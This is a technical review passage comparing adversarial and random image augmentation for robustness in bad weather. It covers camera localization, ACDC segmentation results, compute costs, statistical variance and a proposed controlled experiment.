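Bad weather affects camera localization as well as segmentation. In camera localization, a network estimates from a photograph where the camera was and which way it pointed. In *RADA*, Wang, Saputra and colleagues (2021) trained two localization networks on drives through Oxford under overcast skies and tested them on other drives along the same routes, including one in rain and one in snow.

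RADA is a pixel-level attack with a twist. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a standard attack, moves every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction raises the loss. RADA moves each pixel by

$$r=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\,|g|^{1.5}$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that pixel and $\varepsilon$ sets the overall size. If one pixel has four times the gradient of another, it changes eight times as much. In practice the changes gather on trees and buildings, which tell the network where it is, and mostly spare the road and the sky. Two limits keep the image usable. No pixel may change by more than a tenth of the range of values in the batch, and the result must stay between 0 and 255.

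The table gives the average errors in position and direction for AtLoc, one of the two networks. Lower is better.

| Test drive | No augmentation | Gaussian noise | FGSM | RADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 8.9 m, 4.7° | 10.9 m, 6.0° | 8.1 m, 3.6° | 6.9 m, 3.4° |
| Overexposed | 22.2 m, 17.7° | 8.8 m, 9.4° | 9.5 m, 8.8° | 9.2 m, 8.8° |
| Rain | 9.0 m, 2.2° | 12.4 m, 3.0° | 12.9 m, 2.7° | 6.9 m, 1.9° |
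| Snow | 38.0 m, 8.2° | 29.2 m, 10.8° | 24.6 m, 11.1° | 13.1 m, 8.2° |

In snow, RADA cuts the position error by almost two thirds and leaves the direction error unchanged. In rain, it cuts the position error by about a quarter, while the two standard methods, random Gaussian noise and adversarial FGSM, both increase it. RADA differs from both in where it puts its changes and how large they are.

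An ablation supports this. Without the limit on the size of each change, the position error in rain is 8.8 m, about the same as with no augmentation. Without the limit to valid pixel values, it is 11.0 m, and with neither limit it is 17.3 m, nearly twice the error with no augmentation. As with fog density and AugMix's operation strengths, constraining the adversary too loosely hurts performance.

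### How strong was the random control?

The Gaussian noise had a variance of 0.05, or a standard deviation of 0.22. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is 57 brightness levels out of 255, enough to cover a street image in heavy static. RADA's changes stay below a tenth of the range. The noise raised the position error of MapNet, the other network, from 9.8 m to 69.5 m in sunshine. Beating such a destructive control is not much of an achievement, and it does not show that adversarial choice is better than random choice. A matched control would make random changes of RADA's size to the same trees and buildings.

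The MapNet results also probably contain at least one copying mistake, because RADA's errors on the overexposed drive and FGSM's errors on the sunny drive are both listed as 16.89 m and 11.65°. If RADA's entry for the sunny drive is right, RADA raised MapNet's error there from 9.8 m to 17.3 m.

Each weather condition comes from a single drive, so thousands of frames amount to one sample of rain and one of snow. The snow route had only one training drive, ten days after the snow test, while the other routes had two each. Part of the large error in snow may come from having less training data. Wang, Saputra and colleagues ran no night test, and they expect night to need more than RADA.

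A further experiment in the paper makes the rain result look fragile. It varied the share of rainy images in training.

| Rainy images in training | AtLoc in rain | AtLoc with RADA in rain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 m, 46.6° | 34.6 m, 55.2° |
| 20% | 28.3 m, 24.4° | 16.3 m, 5.3° |
| 40% | 24.1 m, 29.9° | 11.0 m, 7.6° |

With no rainy images in training, RADA reduces the position error by 9% but increases the direction error. Both errors are also far larger than in the main experiment, where the same network was off by only 9.0 m in rain. The two experiments must have used different data, and RADA's benefit in unseen rain evidently depends on the data. RADA does much better when a fifth of the training images show rain, but that result doesn't apply to a model trained only on good-weather images.

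### AugMax and adversarial policies

None of these three studies includes AugMax or a policy like the one in *Adversarial AutoAugment*. Other work comes close. *Time To Shine* (Rothmeier, 2024) compares AutoAugment, RandAugment, AugMix and TrivialAugment for object detection in extreme weather, but none of these four methods searches for alterations that raise the loss. Shen, Zheng and colleagues trained on adversarially degraded images in their 2021 method for predicting steering angles, which led to the sensitivity-guided one, but their snow, fog and frost were simulated. Park and Shim test a learned policy in real bad weather, but on LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. Their policy removes points from a laser scan, which has no obvious equivalent for a photograph.

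A forecast for AugMax has to be based on synthetic corruptions, where its lead over AugMix in matched comparisons was at most 0.93 points. In the repainting experiment by Michaelis and colleagues, the relative gain on real conditions was at most about an eighth of the gain on synthetic ones. If AugMax's lead shrank by a similar proportion, it would be about a tenth of a point, and no existing set of labelled weather photographs is large enough to reveal a difference that small. The shrinkage could be different for segmentation, or for a network with AugMax's normalization layers.

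### ACDC scores in 2026

The models in these comparisons are now far behind the best results. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ICM*, report 75.7 mIoU on ACDC, 1.9 points above the previous best result for their setting. Their model starts from DINOv3, the successor of DINOv2, and learns from labelled Cityscapes images and unlabelled ACDC images. Leta and colleagues reach 75.07 with a much smaller network that runs in real time, but they also train on ACDC's labels. In 2021, a large HRNet needed those labels to reach 75.0, about the same score that Li, Liu and colleagues reach without them.

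A model can come within about three points of ICM without any bad-weather photographs in its segmentation training. The 2026 system built on CLIP and DINOv2 was trained on Cityscapes alone and averages 72.8 over the four conditions. The gap is approximate because 72.8 is a simple average rather than a pooled score. The methods in the PSPNet table all score about 26, so pretraining has done far more for these scores than any choice between random and adversarial augmentation.

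ICM itself uses an augmentation that depends on the model's mistakes, but it does nearly the opposite of a worst-case search. Like the sensitivity-guided method, it uses the model to find what is hard and then makes the training images easier. It divides each image into 64 patches and finds those where the model is least sure, such as a stretch of snowy sidewalk. It then covers them with pixels of the same class from patches where the model is confident, and trains the network to give consistent answers before and after the change. It does this only for eight background classes, including road, sidewalk, building and sky, because pieces of road can be rearranged and still be road, which isn't true of a cyclist. The module adds 1.3 to 2 points to the method it builds on.

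LiDSeg also relies on synthetic fog. Before LiDSeg trains on any ACDC images, part of the network learns to turn foggy Cityscapes images back into clear ones. This training moves through the three fog densities on a fixed schedule that doesn't depend on the current loss.

### Does augmentation still matter?

Large pretrained models have not closed the gap between clear and adverse scenes. *AdaDCP* (2025), which adapts such a model from clear to adverse scenes by separating its features by frequency, describes the remaining gap as huge. Li and colleagues report a similar problem with DINOv3, and give snow-covered sidewalks and the boundaries between sky, trees and buildings on dark nights as typical failures.

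The gains from augmentation seem to get smaller as the starting model improves. In *Weather-Oriented Domain Generalization of Semantic Segmentation*, randomized simulated weather raised mIoU by more than nine points on average over fog, night, rain and snow. Shapiro and colleagues' rule-based weather added at most 2.8 points to REIN, which has a large pretrained backbone. This contrast overstates the effect of pretraining because the two experiments differ in recipe as well as starting model, and REIN had already been trained on clear images from ACDC.

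Zheng and colleagues found a similar decline on clear images. As they expected, their method's advantage over the standard recipe was smaller with a newer, more robust network: 2.0 points with PSPNet and 0.03 with SegFormer. Worst-case augmentation is probably no exception, because it relies on finding images that are hard for the model but still readable, and there are fewer of these in daylight fog when the backbone is better.

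Night is different because scores are still in the high fifties and simple darkening still helps. Neither AdvStyle's comparison nor the ACDC results above compare random and adversarial searches for dark images on a modern backbone. That experiment would take little work by current standards, because the darkening recipe has only a few settings, ACDC supplies the labelled night images, and the gain from random darkening has already been measured and can serve as the baseline.

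## How compute, diversity and severity can look like an adversarial gain

When an adversarial run beats a random one, it is natural to conclude that choosing alterations by their loss helped. The two scores alone don't establish that. In full, the argument is:

1. The adversarial run scored higher than the random run.
2. The gap is too large to be due to chance.
3. Both runs had the same network, loss function, computing budget and tuning effort.
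4. Both runs trained on equally severe and equally varied images.
5. Therefore, the adversarial choice of settings caused the gap.

Few published comparisons satisfy every premise. AugMax's main reported lead over AugMix does not satisfy the third, because the two used different normalization layers. The fourth is the hardest to satisfy, since searching for high loss nearly always makes the augmentation more severe. If the search does nothing else, random augmentation with stronger settings would give the same gain.

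### Counting passes

A network computes its prediction in a forward pass and the gradients for training in a backward pass. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the backward pass of a deep network usually takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. If a forward pass takes 1 unit of computation, training on one image takes about 3.

Suppose every rule trains on the clear image and one altered copy, as in the 2026 traffic-sign study. The table leaves out the compute needed to generate the weather.

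| Rule | Search | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random draw | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Worst of ten draws | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Ten gradient steps | 30 | 6 | 36 |

Worst-of-ten selection needs only forward passes, while each gradient step also needs a backward pass. About half the computation in a backward pass goes to gradients for the network's weights, which the search doesn't use. Skipping them could bring the last total down to about 26.

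A run with random augmentation could use the compute it saves to train on more images. Each additional altered copy takes 3 units, so the compute for worst-of-ten selection is enough for the clear image and four random copies, with 1 unit left over. The compute for ten full gradient steps is enough for the clear image and eleven random copies, or for six times as many epochs with one copy.

Leaving out the generator can understate the compute used by the search. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues report that training with one randomly generated weather image took longer than pixel-level adversarial training, which runs ten attack steps on the classifier but uses no generator. Their classifier was tiny, so the generator probably took up most of the training time. Worst-of-ten selection runs the generator ten times instead of once, so the true compute ratio may have been closer to 10 to 1 than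 to the table's 16 to 6. The table's ratio is about right when the fog is computed from an equation.

### What more random copies are worth

Training on several randomly altered copies of each image can raise accuracy as much as many published adversarial methods do. Hoffer, Ben-Nun and colleagues (2019), in *Augment your batch*, put these copies in the same training batch. On ImageNet, four copies raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.3% to 76.86%, and eight raised AlexNet's from 58.25% to 62.31%. On CIFAR-10, forty copies raised a small ResNet's accuracy from 93.7% to 95.43%.

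These runs used more computation than their baselines, so they show how much extra computation can help. Hoffer and colleagues also compared a run that put ten altered copies of each image in the same batch with a run that used equally large batches for ten times as many epochs. Both processed the same number of altered images, but the run with the copies in the same batch scored about half a point higher. The results of random augmentation therefore depend partly on how the extra computation is used.

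In *Drawing Multiple Augmentation Samples Per Image During Training Efficiently Decreases Test Error* (2021), Fort, Brock and colleagues tuned the learning rate and the number of epochs separately for each number of copies per image. They kept the batch size at 1,024, so extra copies replaced other images in the batch. Four copies per image reached 73.7% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 72.1% for one copy, without more weight updates. *MultiGrain* (2019) also found a gain at a fixed batch size.

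They argue that augmentation helps by changing the average gradient, while the randomness of each draw hinders training. Averaging over several augmented copies of each image removes some of that randomness, so a random-augmentation run with one draw per image is a noisier control than necessary.

However, results from the same paper are a reason not to attribute every adversarial gain to compute. Expanding the batch from 64 images to sixteen copies of each raised the best accuracy only from 74.1% to 74.3%. The sixteen-copy run needed half as many epochs but about eight times as much computation. Extra copies helped much more with large batches, where ordinary training did worse.

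All of these results are for clean photographs. There is less evidence for weather, and it is less consistent. In Robey's thesis, five random draws did better than one in heavy haze but worse in heavy rain.

A more recent paper, *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025), tries to separate the number of altered copies of each image from the length of training. It varies the number of copies from 1 to 16 over a single epoch, and separately varies the epochs from 1 to 4 with four copies. Both series also change the amount of computation. The fairest comparison is between sixteen copies for one epoch and four copies for four epochs, because both process sixteen images per original and differ only in variety.

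### Worst of ten as a random draw

For a simple alteration such as fog, worst-of-$k$ selection can be equivalent to a purely random method. Suppose that severity $s$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and that the loss on every image always rises with severity. The worst of $k$ draws is then simply the most severe one. It is below $s$ only if all $k$ draws are, so

$$P(s_{\max}\le s)=s^k$$

The density is $k s^{k-1}$, which is a Beta($k$,1) distribution. Its mean and standard deviation are

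$$\text{mean}=\frac{k}{k+1},\qquad \text{SD}=\sqrt{\frac{k}{(k+1)^2(k+2)}}$$

| Draws | Mean severity | Standard deviation | Images below half strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 3% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.1% |

A random method can sample from this distribution by drawing $u$ uniformly from $[0,1]$ and setting the severity to $u^{1/k}$. With $k=10$ and $u=0.5$, the severity is 0.93. For $k=10$, the training images have the same distribution as those from worst-of-ten selection, so the two methods can differ only by chance. But the random method uses 6 units of compute per image instead of 16, and it doesn't use the loss to choose the severity.

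If worst-of-ten selection beats uniform sampling under these conditions, the gain must come from the change in severity, in diversity or in both. A run at a constant severity of 0.91 would help separate them, because it has the same average severity as worst-of-ten selection but no spread.

Worst-of-ten selection leaves the milder half of the range almost empty, and this loss of diversity could matter. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) advises filling the region close to the original image densely, so that the model stays robust to unanticipated changes. Lost diversity may partly explain why AdvMix, which used the worst of five strengths, did worse than AugMix.

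### A severity control in practice

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, show how much the severity of the random control can matter. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet images with either random Gaussian noise or adversarial noise. For the adversarial noise, a small second network learned the kind of noise that most confused the classifier, with its overall size held fixed. The table gives accuracy on the blur, weather and digital corruptions in ImageNet-C, excluding the noise corruptions.

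| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No added noise | 42.3 |
| Random noise, strength drawn from five values | 45.2 |
| Random noise, one tuned strength | 47.1 |
| Adversarial noise | 47.7 |
| Adversarial noise, without replay | 46.5 |

The adversary leads random noise of varying strength by 2.5 points, but leads random noise at the best single strength by only 0.6. About three quarters of the apparent adversarial gain disappears when the random noise is tuned to a better strength. That tuned strength was a standard deviation of 0.5, while the varying strengths were drawn from five values no higher than 0.38.

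Rusak and colleagues chose the strength of the tuned random noise by its score on ImageNet-C itself, which makes this control look somewhat better than it should. But adversarial noise beat the control only with replay, meaning that some images received noise from earlier stages of the search. Replay added 1.2 points, twice the adversary's final lead.

The weather experiments point the same way: in synthetic rain, the training severity mattered more than the search method.

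### When the worst setting varies

The equivalence with a Beta distribution fails when the most damaging setting differs between images. Suppose darkness is the worst alteration for a photograph of a narrow street and fog is the worst for one of an open highway. An adversary darkens the street and adds fog to the highway. A random method that applies darkness and fog equally often produces the same overall mixture, but it gives each photograph its worst alteration only half the time. If matching alterations to images helps the model learn, no random distribution can fully replace the search.

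A simple way to test this is to search for the worst setting for each image as usual, then shuffle the settings among the images in the batch before training. Shuffling preserves the severity, diversity and computation, and breaks only the link between a setting and the image it was chosen for. The test requires settings that can be applied to any image, such as fog densities and style codes, so it doesn't work for pixel-level changes.

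The equivalence also fails if the worst setting changes during training, as in the example with three fog densities. A fixed distribution can't reproduce that change, though a schedule might. The policies that Zhang and colleagues replayed on other networks kept most of their benefit on ImageNet, so a good schedule may be enough.

Blaas and colleagues found that random augmentation was competitive even with an optimal adversary, which suggests these advantages are often small. They should be larger when an alteration has several interacting settings than when only fog density varies.

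### Tuning effort

Researchers usually know their own method better than the baseline and may tune it more, which can produce a gap even when the methods are equally good. Suppose that scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points and that the settings tried make no real difference. The best of two runs will average 0.3 points above the mean, and the best of twenty will average 0.9 above it. If the researchers choose the best run by its test score, a method with twenty runs will appear 0.6 points better on average than one with two.

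Sometimes the competing method gets more tuning than the proposed one. *MaxUp* (Gong, Ren and colleagues, 2020) compared a worst-of-$m$ method with adversarial training by gradient search, on a task that measures guaranteed resistance to pixel-level attacks. Tuning the worst-of-$m$ method took 20 trained models, while tuning the gradient search took more than 150. The worst-of-$m$ method still matched or beat the gradient search at every attack size, and its smaller tuning effort makes this result more convincing than the scores alone would.

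The severity limit is the most important setting to tune. A few trials with weaker random noise would have given the Oxford localization experiment a much better control.

### Seeds and small weather sets

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can score about the same on ordinary images and diverge on harder ones. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found this in several applications, including computer vision. Stable scores on clear Cityscapes images therefore don't guarantee stable scores in fog. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) also found that the choice of training and test data caused much more variation than the initial weights.

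More test images cannot remove the variation between training runs. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, added it to a statistical model of medical image segmentation. If both methods have the same variability, and each score is an average over $m$ training runs, the standard error of the gap between them is given by

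$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{2s^2(1-r)}{n}+\frac{2\delta^2}{m}$$

where $n$ is the number of test images, $s$ is how much scores vary between images, $r$ is the correlation between the two methods' scores and $\delta$ is how much scores vary between training runs. Only the first term shrinks as the test set grows.

Their medical estimates are $s=19.7$ points, $r=0.67$ and $\delta=1$ point. The table shows how large a lead must be, given these values, before the chance that the true order is reversed drops below 5%. The sizes are those of ACDC's validation set for one condition, its test set for one condition and its whole test set.

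| Test images | One run per method | Five runs per method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 points | 2.9 points |
| 500 | 2.6 points | 1.6 points |
| 2,000 | 2.4 points | 1.2 points |

This is only a rough guide, because street scenes may vary less or more than medical scans, and the medical score is averaged over images while mIoU pools their pixels. Still, many differences in the weather literature are below two points and come from single runs. In medical imaging, *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) estimated that 53% of segmentation papers had more than a 5% chance of wrongly claiming to outperform another method. This means that their evidence was weak, not that 53% of the claims are false.

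The table also assumes that the test images are independent, which street images are not. Images from one drive share the same rain, light and kind of road. Suppose that 500 images come from 20 drives of 25 images each, and that the gap between two methods has a correlation of 0.2 between images from the same drive (the numbers are invented). The effective number of images is

$$\frac{500}{1+(25-1)\times 0.2}\approx 86$$

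so the result is about as uncertain as one from 86 unrelated photographs.

A bootstrap over whole drives takes this into account. *CGOcc* (2026), a paper on reconstructing driving scenes in three dimensions, uses such a method with 150 scenes:

1. Draw 150 scenes at random, with repeats allowed, and use the same draw for both models.
2. Add up each model's confusion matrices, which count how often it assigns each class to each other class, over the drawn scenes.
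3. Compute both mIoU scores from the totals and record the gap.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps.

This percentile method was also the most robust in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), a large comparison of ways to compute confidence intervals. The interval accounts for the choice of scenes but not for variation between training runs, so a comparison still needs several seeds. The bootstrap also can't make up for testing on a single rainy drive. Outside researchers can't compute the confusion matrices for ACDC's test images themselves, because the labels are hidden.

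### The case for searching anyway

Some adversarial searches add too little compute for it to explain much of their gain. One gradient step adds 3 units of compute to the 6 that random augmentation uses, and AugMax's full training takes only 45% longer than AugMix's. In *Adversarial AutoAugment*, the search adds almost no compute because the controller learns from losses that training already computes. The random-policy control used eight copies per image, as the adversary did, so extra copies cannot explain the adversary's one-point lead on ImageNet.

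An adversary can also reduce the compute spent on tuning. The Beta control takes little compute once somebody knows that high severities help, but finding that out takes training runs. Rusak and colleagues considered nine noise strengths. Nine complete runs with random augmentation would take more compute than one adversarial run with ten gradient steps per image, which takes six times as much as a random run. However, the adversary's severity cap needs tuning too, which limits the saving.

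Gong and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for taking the maximum. If the alterations are small Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected loss on the worst of $m$ copies is approximately

$$\ell(x)+c\,\|\nabla_x \ell(x)\|$$

where $c$ grows in proportion to $\sigma\sqrt{\log m}$. The second term penalizes a loss that changes quickly around the image, so training makes the model smoother. Averaging over the copies has no such term, because noise in opposite directions cancels out.

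This argument applies less well to fog, which only reduces contrast. If the loss is $\ell_0+gs$ at severity $s$, uniform sampling gives an average loss of $\ell_0+0.5g$ and worst-of-ten selection gives $\ell_0+0.91g$. Both penalize the slope $g$, and the random Beta control penalizes it exactly as much as the search does. The argument is stronger for changes that can go in either direction, such as a shift in tint, which may be one reason AdvStyle did well.

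In experiments with MaxUp, training a ResNet-110 on the worst of four augmented copies of each image raised its CIFAR-100 accuracy to 75.26%, from 73.64% with one random copy. Using the worst of twenty reached only 74.37%. If a forward pass counts as one unit of compute and a backward pass as two, choosing among four copies takes 6 units and training on one random copy takes 3, so the comparison lacks a random run with twice the compute. Training on all four copies would take 12 units, and if it did no better, choosing the worst copy would be more efficient.

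Some evidence also favors adversarial choice when the changes are very small. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) reports that training against tiny worst-case changes beat training with Gaussian noise and helped with every type of corruption. However, Rusak and colleagues found that ordinary pixel-level adversarial training lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 29.1%, with especially large losses on fog and reduced contrast. The two papers used different kinds of attack, but the size of the allowed change probably explains much of the disagreement.

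Finally, random draws are inefficient when a damaging combination is rare. Suppose a model fails only when darkness, rain and glare are each in the top tenth of their range. One random draw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing this combination, and ten draws have about a 1% chance. A gradient search could find it in a few steps if the loss rises steadily towards it. This is the best case for an adversary, and it resembles Volpi and Murino's digit experiment.

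### A decisive experiment

A fair test could train a segmentation model with a modern pretrained backbone on Cityscapes and add rule-based fog, rain, snow and darkness to the images. Every run would use the same operations and limits and choose each type of weather with equal probability. The runs would differ only in the settings within each type.

| Run | Settings for each image | What the adversary's lead over this run measures |
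|---|---|---|
| Uniform | one uniform random draw | all the differences together |
| Uniform, full budget | uniform draws, with more copies or epochs until the cost equals the adversary's | the benefit beyond extra compute |
| Pooled | random draws from all the settings that the adversary used during its run | the benefit of timing and of matching settings to images |
| Shuffled | a full search on the run's own model, with the results shuffled within each batch | the benefit of matching settings to images |
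| Adversarial | ten gradient steps | – |

The adversarial, pooled and shuffled runs would use the same number of weight updates and one altered copy per image. All runs would use the same network, loss and normalization. Each method would get the same number of trials, say twenty, to tune the learning rate and the severity limit. The tuning budget matters because Fort and colleagues found that the best learning rate can depend on the number of copies.

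ACDC's validation images could be used for tuning, since they show different places from the test images. The researchers would then fix all settings, train each method with ten new seeds and evaluate once on the ACDC test set, scoring fog, rain, snow and night separately. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.5 points, the standard error of the gap between two ten-run averages is 0.22 points, small enough to detect a real difference of one point. The benchmark's organisers would have to supply the bootstrap intervals over drives.

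ACDC's matching clear-weather images would show whether a gain was specific to bad weather. IDD-AW would show whether the gain carried over to Indian roads, and whether the tuning had overfitted to Swiss ones. Programmed corruptions should not be used to choose the winner, because the sensitivity-guided method of Zheng and colleagues came out ahead on them but not in real weather.

The result would favour adversarial choice if the adversarial run scored at least one point higher than both the full-budget uniform run and the shuffled run in at least one condition, with confidence intervals for both leads above zero after correction for testing four conditions. The lead should also be larger in bad weather than on the clear partner images. The result would favour random augmentation if, in all four conditions, the intervals ruled out an adversarial lead of one point or more over the best random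 run.

Mixed results would be useful too. If the adversary beat the full-budget uniform run but tied with the pooled run, an engineer could skip the search and draw harsher settings. If it beat the pooled run but tied with the shuffled one, the timing of the settings would matter, but not which image each was applied to, and a schedule of random settings might be enough.
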